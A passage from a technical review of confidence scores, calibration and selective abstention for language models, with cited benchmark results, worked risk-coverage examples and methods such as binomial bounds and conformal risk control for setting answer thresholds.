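Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The two benchmarks, both multiple choice, were ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The model picked the option with the highest average log-probability, and Phalod scored that answer by its average log-probability, its summed log-probability and P(True). The results for Qwen-7B follow.

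| Benchmark | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | P(True) | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed log-probability | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
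| TruthfulQA | P(True) | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed log-probability | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

Under forced commitment, the error on ARC-Challenge was 39.8%. Gating on the average log-probability barely reduced it, while gating on P(True) reduced it a great deal. At 80% coverage the summed score did better still, without a second pass, but at 50% coverage P(True) did better. The summed score also selected its own answers, which sometimes differed from the ones P(True) judged, so part of its lead at 80% may come from selecting better answers.

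On TruthfulQA, the summed score performed best throughout, and P(True) failed badly for some of the other models. For TinyLlama-1.1B, its AUROC was 0.363, well below chance, so a gate based on it would have favoured wrong answers. For Qwen-1.5B, changing the opening sentence of the follow-up question raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. P(True) may fail here because a model that has absorbed a misconception will endorse it again when asked. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but notes that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to confirm it.

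### Stated confidence

The model can also state its confidence in words or as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model that returns text, but the numbers may be useless. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark, so no threshold could separate those answers.

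In the first of the experiment's two phases, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told about the second. In the second phase, it received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could therefore compare how well the same rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model later chose to show it.

Across four models without reasoning and two benchmarks, ratings on a verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. The verbal ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26, while token probability showed little or no such difference in most cases. In four reasoning models, the verbal ratings also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases, with a median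 difference of 0.16.

This difference could arise even if the rating is purely an estimate of correctness, because a model that withholds an answer whenever its rating is below some level makes decisions that the rating predicts very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. The test assumes that token probability captures most of the available evidence about correctness, which is plausible for the models without reasoning.

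A gate on stated confidence may therefore add little to the model's tendency to keep an answer. Stated confidence is still useful, because in the reasoning models it predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two, and on some services it is the only score available from a single answer.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Agreement is the top candidate's share of the samples. It is easy to compute when answers are numbers or option letters. For sentences, the system has to decide which ones mean the same. Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

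H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …),

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the groups' shares. Low entropy means high confidence. With natural logarithms, the 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80, and ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. Entropy and margin can disagree. A 7–3 split has an entropy of 0.61 and a 7–1–1–1 split has 0.94, so entropy treats the first as more confident, while the margins of 0.4 and 0.6 favour the second.

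Grouping sampled answers by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from looking like doubt, which a token-based score cannot do. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that confidence measured by sampling was remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions for base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. In Althoubi's comparison, agreement among eight samples was the strongest single score. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other benchmarks.

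### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling works well on questions like the birthday in the first section, where the model invents a new answer each time. It fails when the model has learned something false. A model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would say so every time.

Agreement estimates how often the model gives a particular answer, which may be very different from the probability that the answer is right. If the model gives one wrong answer 97% of the time, ten samples will be unanimous about 74% of the time, and drawing more samples only brings the estimate closer to 0.97. Because unanimous agreement is the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to release an answer will also release a unanimous wrong one. The same is true of thresholds on margins and semantic entropy.

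In a study cited by Althoubi, Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and separated errors that every sample repeated from the rest. Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Ding, whom Althoubi also cites, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, even when agreement was above 0.8. The 48% figure is imprecise because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for certain option positions.

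Althoubi's own experiment suggests that reasoning makes this worse. It measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched, using the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. So a gate on a reasoning model has fewer errors to catch, but they are harder to tell from right answers. Agreement had a slightly lower AUROC with reasoning on in both model sizes, although the difference was not consistent across individual benchmarks.

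Consistency is also a poor reason to trust one model over another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after allowing for their scores on medical tests. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where those mistakes would occur.

A gate can catch an error repeated across samples only if it uses information from outside them. That information could come from a document lookup or from a second model with different training, unless that model has learned the same falsehood.

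### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. An operator trains it on questions with known answers, and running it afterwards takes almost no compute.

A model's activations may not contain much more information about correctness than its token probabilities and stated confidence do. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had given an answer. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly what token probability and two kinds of stated confidence achieved together. Probes trained to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer reached 0.94, even though the model had not yet been asked whether it would. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, similarly found that models encode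 calibration and stated confidence in orthogonal directions. If so, a model's activations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

A probe's performance also depends on the questions it was trained on. Althoubi trained one on MATH-500, and it did worse on other benchmarks in six of eight models. Combining the probe with five other scores beat plain agreement by only 0.012 AUROC when the test included MATH-500, and did not beat it on the four benchmarks not used in training.

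### Ranking and calibration

If a confidence score s runs too high, an operator can rescale it with a strictly increasing function φ, which preserves the order of scores. For a threshold τ, s ≥ τ exactly when φ(s) ≥ φ(τ), so at any given coverage the gate releases the same answers and makes the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this argument in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* to show that such rescaling can repair calibration without improving the trade-off between coverage and error.

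The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T chosen using questions with known answers. With two options and a logit gap of d, the top option's probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). Setting T = 2 lowers 98% to 88% and 88% to 73%, which leaves their order unchanged.

Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, but with three or more options it can occasionally change which of two questions has the higher top probability. Suppose one question's options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another's have 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. With T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.49, so the first question now ranks higher. Such changes have little effect overall. In Phalod's tests, temperature scaling moved Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.550 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.593 to 0.576 on TruthfulQA. Rabanser and Papernot found that it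 made image classifiers much better calibrated but hardly changed their trade-off curves. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the curves most, because it changed which images ranked highest.

Some methods of correcting confidence scores make them less useful for gating. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every score in a range with the average accuracy for that range, so all the answers in the range tie and the gate can only choose among them at random.

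A score can also rank answers better than another score while being worse calibrated. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) had a far higher AUROC than the average log-probability, but the average gap between its probability and the actual accuracy was larger (0.24 against 0.17). An operator who gates on P(True) should therefore test the cutoff on graded answers instead of simply setting it to the break-even probability.

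Calibration suffers more than ranking when a scoring rule is applied to a new model. Althoubi fitted a score-combining rule on Google's Gemma 3 models and applied it to the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Its calibration error there was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a rule fitted on Olmo 3. Most rules transferred this way still ranked answers well.

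## How accuracy changes with the deferral rate

Even with a score that ranks answers well, the designer still has to decide how many to defer. In the worked example, the score sorts 100 answers into five groups of 20. Raising the threshold past one group at a time gives five points on the risk-coverage curve.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Selective risk | Errors avoided by this step | Right answers lost by this step |
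|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 34 | 66% | 34% | – | – |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 75% | 25% | 14 | 6 |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% | 10% | 6 | 14 |
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 5% | 3 | 17 |

Deferring the lowest-confidence group avoids 14 errors and loses only 6 right answers. Reducing coverage from 40% to 20% halves the error rate, but it avoids only 3 errors and loses 17 right answers. Going from forced commitment to 20% coverage avoids 33 of the 34 errors and loses 47 of the 66 right answers.

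*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes the curve by sorting n graded answers from most to least confident and, for each i from 1 to n, plotting the error rate among the top i answers against a coverage of i/n. The whole curve requires only one run of the model on the test set, and a larger test set makes the curve finer.

### Random and perfect deferral

Random deferral gives one reference line for judging a curve. It leaves the expected accuracy at 66% at any coverage, so the line is flat at an error rate of 34%. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of when to trust safety filters' decisions, plots this line alongside its measured curves.

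A perfect selector defers every wrong answer before any right one. Let a be the accuracy under forced commitment and c the coverage. While c is above a, the selector releases all the right answers, and the remaining c − a are errors, so

selective risk = (c − a)/c = 1 − a/c.

At 80% coverage in the worked example, this is 14/80, or 17.5%. The risk reaches zero at 66% coverage, which equals the accuracy under forced commitment. Deferring more than 34% of the questions only removes right answers.

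At 80% coverage, the example's gate has an error rate of 25%, a little over halfway from the 34% expected with random deferral to the 17.5% possible with perfect deferral. The perfect line also shows which targets are impossible. If a model is right 40% of the time, no confidence score can bring its error rate below 50% at 80% coverage.

### Why the first deferrals usually help most

Suppose the released answers have accuracy A, and the gate then defers a further slice of them with accuracy q. The accuracy of the rest rises by

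(A − q) × (size of the slice)/(coverage that remains).

In the example, the first step defers answers that are right 30% of the time and raises accuracy from 66% to 75%, a gain of 36 × 20/80 = 9 percentage points. The last step defers answers that are right 85% of the time and raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, a gain of 5 × 20/20 = 5 points. If the confidence score ranks answers well, the least confident slice has the most errors, so early deferrals avoid the most errors per right answer lost. The gains in accuracy shrink more slowly than the number of errors avoided, because each error makes up a larger share of the remaining answers as more are deferred.

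*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured curve with the same shape for Qwen3-8B, which answered trivia questions behind a gate based on semantic entropy. Cutting coverage from 78.1% to 60.2% lowered the error rate from 18.8% to 8.6%, and a further cut to 46.0% lowered it to 3.2%. These figures imply that about 53% of the answers the first cut withheld were wrong, compared with 26% of those the second withheld.

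### Flat and reversed curves

By the same formula, accuracy stays the same if the deferred answers are as accurate as the remaining ones, and falls if they are more accurate. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) call a confidence score rank-calibrated if answers in any confidence band are wrong at least as often as answers above it. They prove that with such a score, raising the threshold never raises the error rate.

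*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tests systems that retrieve documents before answering, on questions biased to draw in misleading documents. With a standard score for document relevance, accuracy barely changed as the deferral rate rose, because misleading documents can be highly relevant to the question. A score designed to measure whether the evidence was safe to rely on raised accuracy from 52.6% with no deferral to 62.0% at a 20% deferral rate and 78.0% at 50%. These figures imply that only about 15% of the answers withheld at the 20% deferral rate would have been right.

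Accuracy can fall as the deferral rate rises if a model repeats the same errors in every sample, because a higher threshold then removes right answers and leaves these errors in place. At very low coverage, measured accuracy can also fluctuate by chance because few answers remain. The bound that Abdaljalil and colleagues use puts an error rate measured on 200 answers within about 10 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, and one measured on 20 answers within about 30 points.

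### What the summary numbers hide

Papers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. In the worked example, selective risk averages 18.1% over the five points. At those points, random deferral averages 34% and a perfect selector 10.3%.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the area as the expected error rate at a randomly chosen coverage. But an operator usually has a particular coverage in mind, and the score with the smaller area may have a higher error rate there. Suppose another score sorts the same 100 answers into groups with 20, 18, 10, 8 and 10 correct. Its average risk is 17.8%, slightly below the original score's 18.1%, but its error rate at 80% coverage is 30%, compared with 25% for the original. *CorrectGuard* reports a similar case in practice, where a small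 model had the best area on one safety filter but did worse than the fine-tuned models on the strongest filter.

The area also gives great weight to the most confident errors. With 100 answers, an error in first place counts in all 100 averages and adds 5.2 percentage points to the area. An error in 50th place adds 0.7 points, and one in last place adds 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the released errors by all inputs instead of by the answered ones. The area under that curve (AUGRC) is

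AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is again the accuracy under forced commitment. The worked example has an AUROC of 0.79, which gives 10.4%, compared with 17% for random deferral and 5.8% for a perfect selector. With this measure, the error in first place adds 1 point and the one in 50th place adds 0.5.

Both areas depend on the model's accuracy and on how well the confidence score ranks its answers, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even with a worse confidence score. Zhang and colleagues split the risk at a given coverage exactly into these two contributions.

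Risk at a fixed coverage is more useful to an operator who knows how many cases the recipient can take. If a clinic's nurses can handle a fifth of the questions, the operator needs the error rate at 80% coverage, which is 25% in the example. The error rate at full coverage should be reported with it to show how much deferral helped. An error rate of 25% is a 9-point improvement for a model with 66% accuracy at full coverage, but no improvement for a model with 75% accuracy.

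Coverage at a fixed risk suits an operator with an upper limit on errors. *CorrectGuard* uses this measure to compare how many decisions each of its models can keep with an error rate of at most 10%. Coverage can be very sensitive to the limit. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 10% to 9% cuts coverage from 40% to 20%. One or two extra errors among the confident answers could have the same effect.

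### Scores that leave out coverage

Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with a bold one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 10,000 questions, their results would be:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong | 5 | 800 |
| Not answered | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
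| Wrong answers over all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% |

The bold model has higher overall accuracy because an abstention earns no more credit than a wrong answer. The cautious model has a lower rate of wrong answers because an abstention, like a right answer, does not add to that rate. The cautious model also has higher accuracy on answered questions, but this measure leaves out the 9,500 questions that got no answer.

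If a deferral scores zero, the bold model scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 8.4 times the reward for a right one. These scores don't show which model has the better gate, because the bold model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The gates have to be compared with both models answering the same share of questions.

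A change to a system can also affect both its answers and its coverage. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that a group can run on its own computers. Adding the assistant's software to a bare language model cut the error rate among attempted answers from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Right answers rose from about 41 to 56 per 100 questions. A gate cannot add right answers, so much of the improvement must have come from better answering rather than from a move along the risk-coverage curve.

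### Scientific claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested a confidence gate on two scientific benchmarks. A language model first splits a claim or question into short conditions and marks the critical ones. A separate model then estimates whether each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. Fixed rules combine the results into an answer. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition.

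On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against evidence, the error rate was about 60% at full coverage for all six language models. It fell to about 55% at 90% coverage and 50% at 80%. With 40% accuracy, deferring only wrong answers would also give an error rate of 50% at 80% coverage, so almost every deferred answer must have been wrong.

One of the paper's checks suggests that the SciFact test was unusually easy for a gate. Without the evidence comparison, the system fell back on a default answer and was 100% accurate, but its macro-F1, an average of separate scores for the three possible labels, was 0.333. Together, these results imply that every claim in the test had the same correct label. The SciFact curve is therefore weak evidence of how a gate would perform on a realistic mix of supported, refuted and unresolved claims.

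The results were very different on PubMedQA, where the system answers biomedical questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the abstract of a paper.

| Model | Error at 100% coverage | Error at 90% | Error at 80% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
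| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 46.4% |

For all six models, the error rate was higher at 90% and 80% coverage than under forced commitment. With GPT-4o mini, about two thirds of the answers deferred at 80% coverage would have been right, compared with 44% of those the gate released. This may be because the confidence score uses only the strongest evidence on any critical condition, so a single apparent contradiction can produce a confident "no".

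The AURC is well below the full-coverage error rate for every model, so the error rate must fall considerably at lower coverages. Someone who saw only the AURC might conclude that the gate helped at every coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage, but on PubMedQA this can be true only below 80% coverage.

They also argue that abstention matters more than the choice of model, but on PubMedQA the choice of model changed the error rate at full coverage by 21 points, far more than deferring a fifth of the answers did. Flan-T5-large, a small and older model, had the lowest error rate there. The six models performed almost identically on SciFact, but the same separate model checked the evidence in every run, so large differences were unlikely.

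### Medical exam questions

In these experiments, software outside the model applied the threshold. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, instead let the model defer by adding an abstention option to multiple-choice medical questions. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question had four versions: the original, one with the abstention option, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. Each run gives only one point on the risk-coverage plot, because the model sets its own cutoff. A different prompt, such as one that states payoffs, may give another point.

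The table shows MedQA results for prompts without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. The last column is the share of all questions answered correctly divided by the share answered.

| Model | Accuracy without the option | Abstention rate | Right, as a share of all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.6% | 8.9% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
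| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.0% | 19.4% | 37.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 13.1% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 2.7% | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The option to abstain helped Qwen2.5-7B most. When told to reason step by step, it abstained on 60% of questions and got 68.1% of the rest right, compared with 52.8% when it had to answer everything. But its correct answers fell from 52.8 to 27.2 per 100 questions. Abstaining improved Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy no more than random deferral would have.

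Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Among the four Qwen2.5 models in the table, the abstention rate rose with size up to 7 billion parameters and then fell. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, never abstained, even when Machcha and colleagues removed a key fact from each question. It answered 35% of those altered questions incorrectly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

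Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to list to include the right answer 90% of the time. For most models, adding the abstention option increased uncertainty much more than removing a key fact did. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention overall, although four examples cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 38% to 12%.

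Human annotators judged 49 questions with a fact removed and decided that an expert would abstain on 38 of them (78%). The Qwen models abstained on seven, and the annotators agreed with five of those decisions (71%), so the models missed 33 of the 38 cases. The models may have chosen when to abstain no better than chance, since about 78% of random abstentions would have been appropriate, but seven abstentions are too few to be sure.

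### Accuracy on easy questions

A gated system looks accurate largely because it answers the easy questions. In the worked example, forced commitment would be right just as often on the 20 questions where the model is most confident, so the gate's 95% accuracy on them is not evidence of a better model. That figure is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a released answer, provided they know that coverage was 20%.

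*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that deferring usually raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy for the group on which the model does worst, which coverage alone doesn't show. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions in the worked example are about common diseases and 20 are about rare ones, on which the model does worse. Deferring could then raise accuracy overall but lower it on the rare diseases.

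| | Forced commitment | Gated policy at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 56 right of 80 (70%) | 48 right of 55 (87%) |
| Rare diseases | 10 right of 20 (50%) | 2 right of 5 (40%) |
| All | 66 right of 100 (66%) | 50 right of 60 (83%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but people asking about rare diseases get fewer answers, and those answers are less reliable. This happens when the model makes many confident errors on one kind of question, because raising the threshold then removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. An operator can find such problems by reporting coverage and accuracy for each kind of question and grading a sample of the deferred answers.

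Deferred questions are not always the hard ones. *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025) compared five levels of difficulty. On average, models did not abstain much more often on harder questions. In those tests, the models were not raising their accuracy simply by answering the easy questions.

Some questions should get no answer, and counting them with the rest makes low coverage look like a fault. *MuninAI* reports them separately, including a set about invented references, for which coverage should be close to zero. gpt-oss appeared to answer 28% of that set, but 20 of those 28 replies were empty.

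## Setting a threshold that keeps errors below a limit

An operator who can't quantify the harm of errors may still have a limit on them, such as at most 10% wrong among the answers users see. The operator can then choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions within that limit.

The operator first collects calibration questions with known answers. These should resemble the questions users will ask and should not have been used to train the model or adjust its prompt. The system answers each question and records a confidence score, and someone marks the answers right or wrong. The operator then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit.

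For that last step, the operator needs an upper bound on the true error rate, because the observed rate can be lower by chance. In the worked example, 4 of the 40 answers released at 40% coverage are wrong, an observed rate of 10%. But a system with a true rate of 20% would make 4 or fewer errors in 40 answers about 8% of the time.

### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose n of the graded answers pass the threshold and E of those n are wrong. The exact binomial bound (also called the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the error rate u at which a sample of n answers would contain E or fewer errors only 5% of the time. If the true error rate is above the limit, u will be at or below the limit in at most 5% of samples.

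With no errors in 300 released answers, the bound solves

(1 − u)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives u = 1.0%. So a perfect record on 300 answers supports a claim of "at most 1% wrong", but not of "never wrong".

For 10 errors in 200, u is the error rate at which the probability of 10 or fewer errors is 0.05. This gives u = 8.3%, compared with an observed rate of 5%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit but not an 8% one. For the 4 errors in 40 in the worked example, the bound is 21%.

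Only released answers count towards n. At 20% coverage, an operator has to grade 1,500 questions to get 300 released answers. The sample also has to be larger when the true error rate is closer to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 released answers to have an 80% chance of passing when the limit is 10%.

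### Trying several thresholds

The 5% chance of a false pass applies to one threshold that the operator chose in advance. An operator who checks 20 thresholds on the same graded answers and keeps the lowest that passes has 20 chances of a false pass. If all 20 were unsafe and the checks were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice the checks share most of their answers, so the figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

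The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each check gets 0.25%. The bound for no errors in 300 rises from 1.0% to 2.0%, and the bound for 10 errors in 200 rises from 8.3% to 10.9%, which no longer meets a 10% limit.

Another option is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and check it once on the rest, at the full 5%. This avoids the correction but leaves fewer answers for the final check. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both approaches.

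Fixed-sequence testing avoids both problems. As *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains, the operator starts with a very cautious threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first failure. Each check can use the full 5%, because an unsafe threshold can be selected only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. The operator must fix the order in advance, and the starting threshold must release enough answers to pass. For a 10% limit, it must release at least 29, even if none is wrong.

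Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds for their image classifiers by binary search, which needs only about ten checks for 1,000 graded cases. *Learn then Test* (2021) later put such procedures into a general framework. One of its examples is a gate that returns an image classifier's top candidate or abstains.

### Two kinds of error limit

"At most 5% errors" can refer to the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly or to the share of its answers that are wrong. The two are related by

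wrong answers among all inputs = coverage × selective risk.

In the worked example at 40% coverage, 4 of the 40 answers are wrong, which is 10% of the answers but 4% of all 100 questions. Based on the observed error rates, a 5% limit on errors as a share of all questions would allow 40% coverage, while the same limit as a share of answers would allow only 20%.

A limit on errors as a share of all inputs allows a higher error rate among released answers as coverage falls. At 10% coverage, a 5% limit would allow half the released answers to be wrong. This type of limit suits an operator counting the total errors that reach users, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate among released answers.

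### Conformal risk control

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a method that limits an average loss without assuming anything about the model or the quality of its scores. For a gate, the loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or defers. Raising the threshold never increases this loss.

Let W(τ) be the number of wrong answers released at threshold τ among n calibration questions, and let α be the limit. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

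(W(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

In the worked example, α is 5%. The threshold for 60% coverage fails because 11/101 is 10.9%, so the method picks the threshold for 40% coverage, where 5/101 is just under 5%.

The added 1 counts the next user's question as a wrong answer. Suppose that question were already graded and added to the n calibration questions. We could then choose the lowest threshold at which the system releases wrong answers to at most a share α of the n + 1 questions. If each question is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the new one is at most α. The actual method counts the new question as wrong whatever its true result, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold cannot add wrong answers, so the limit still holds.

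The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. This holds if the questions all come independently from the same source, but not if users start asking about a different subject.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with an error rate above the limit. The exact binomial bound caps the probability of this.

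### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the method to Google's Gemini Pro. The model samples several answers, and the same model compares them to find which ones match. The system scores the top candidate by its agreement with the other answers and releases it if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal risk control sets this threshold from the calibration questions.

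In their experiments, the error rate reliably stayed within the limit. On a dataset with long responses, the system abstained much less than one using token probabilities, while on short trivia answers the two performed similarly. The limit applies to the error rate over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains, so a system that always abstained would also meet it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) also assigns no loss to abstentions.

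Any such guarantee depends on the grading. If a grader accepts wrong answers, the threshold will be too low. Random grading mistakes can make it too high when most answers are right, because they mark more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In an experiment by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026), flipping 5% of the calibration grades cut coverage from 84.9% to 56.6% and did not push errors over the limit.

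### Limiting the error rate among answers

The proof of conformal risk control does not apply to the error rate among answers, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises. If a slightly higher threshold removes one right answer from the 40 in the worked example, the rate rises from 4/40 to 4/39. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out this obstacle, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can exceed the limit by almost any amount when the loss can rise with the threshold.

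*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to stable procedures, roughly those whose result changes little when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to gates, and its limit also holds on average over calibration sets. It compares this approach with Bonferroni-corrected binomial tests of 20 thresholds. The binomial tests kept more answers than one version of the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, even though their guarantee covers the particular threshold in use. They therefore look like the better choice for a gate that an operator sets only once.

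Both kinds of guarantee need a strict error limit to make the answers accurate. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports that even the best of the methods it compares got only 75.0% of its released answers right, averaged over six datasets.

### Certified deferral with stated confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used the binomial bound to decide whether small models could safely answer without a person checking. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA and stated their confidence as a whole number. For each benchmark, Shen set the threshold on 200 questions and tested it on the remaining 1,271 for ARC and 617 for TruthfulQA. The correct option always came first in this version of TruthfulQA,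 so Shen shuffled the options before testing.

Shen proves that temperature scaling cannot repair some overconfident models. The method divides log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the stated confidence, by a positive temperature T. If c is above 50%, the logarithm is positive and stays positive after the division, so the rescaled confidence is also above 50%. A model that always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time will remain overconfident at any temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so temperature scaling could not reduce its calibration error below 27.6 percentage points. The best temperature left the error at 28.3 points. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant after the division, reduced it to 6.0.

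This correction did not change the ranking of answers, which was poor. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the 22 combinations of model and benchmark. With a 20% limit on errors among answers, only three combinations had a threshold that passed.

| Model and benchmark | Error under forced commitment | Coverage with the guarantee | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
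| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC, both models' error rates were already well below the limit under forced commitment, so the gate was barely needed. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where the gate brought an error rate from above the limit to below it, and it did so by deferring 56% of the questions. About 73% of those deferred answers would have been right.

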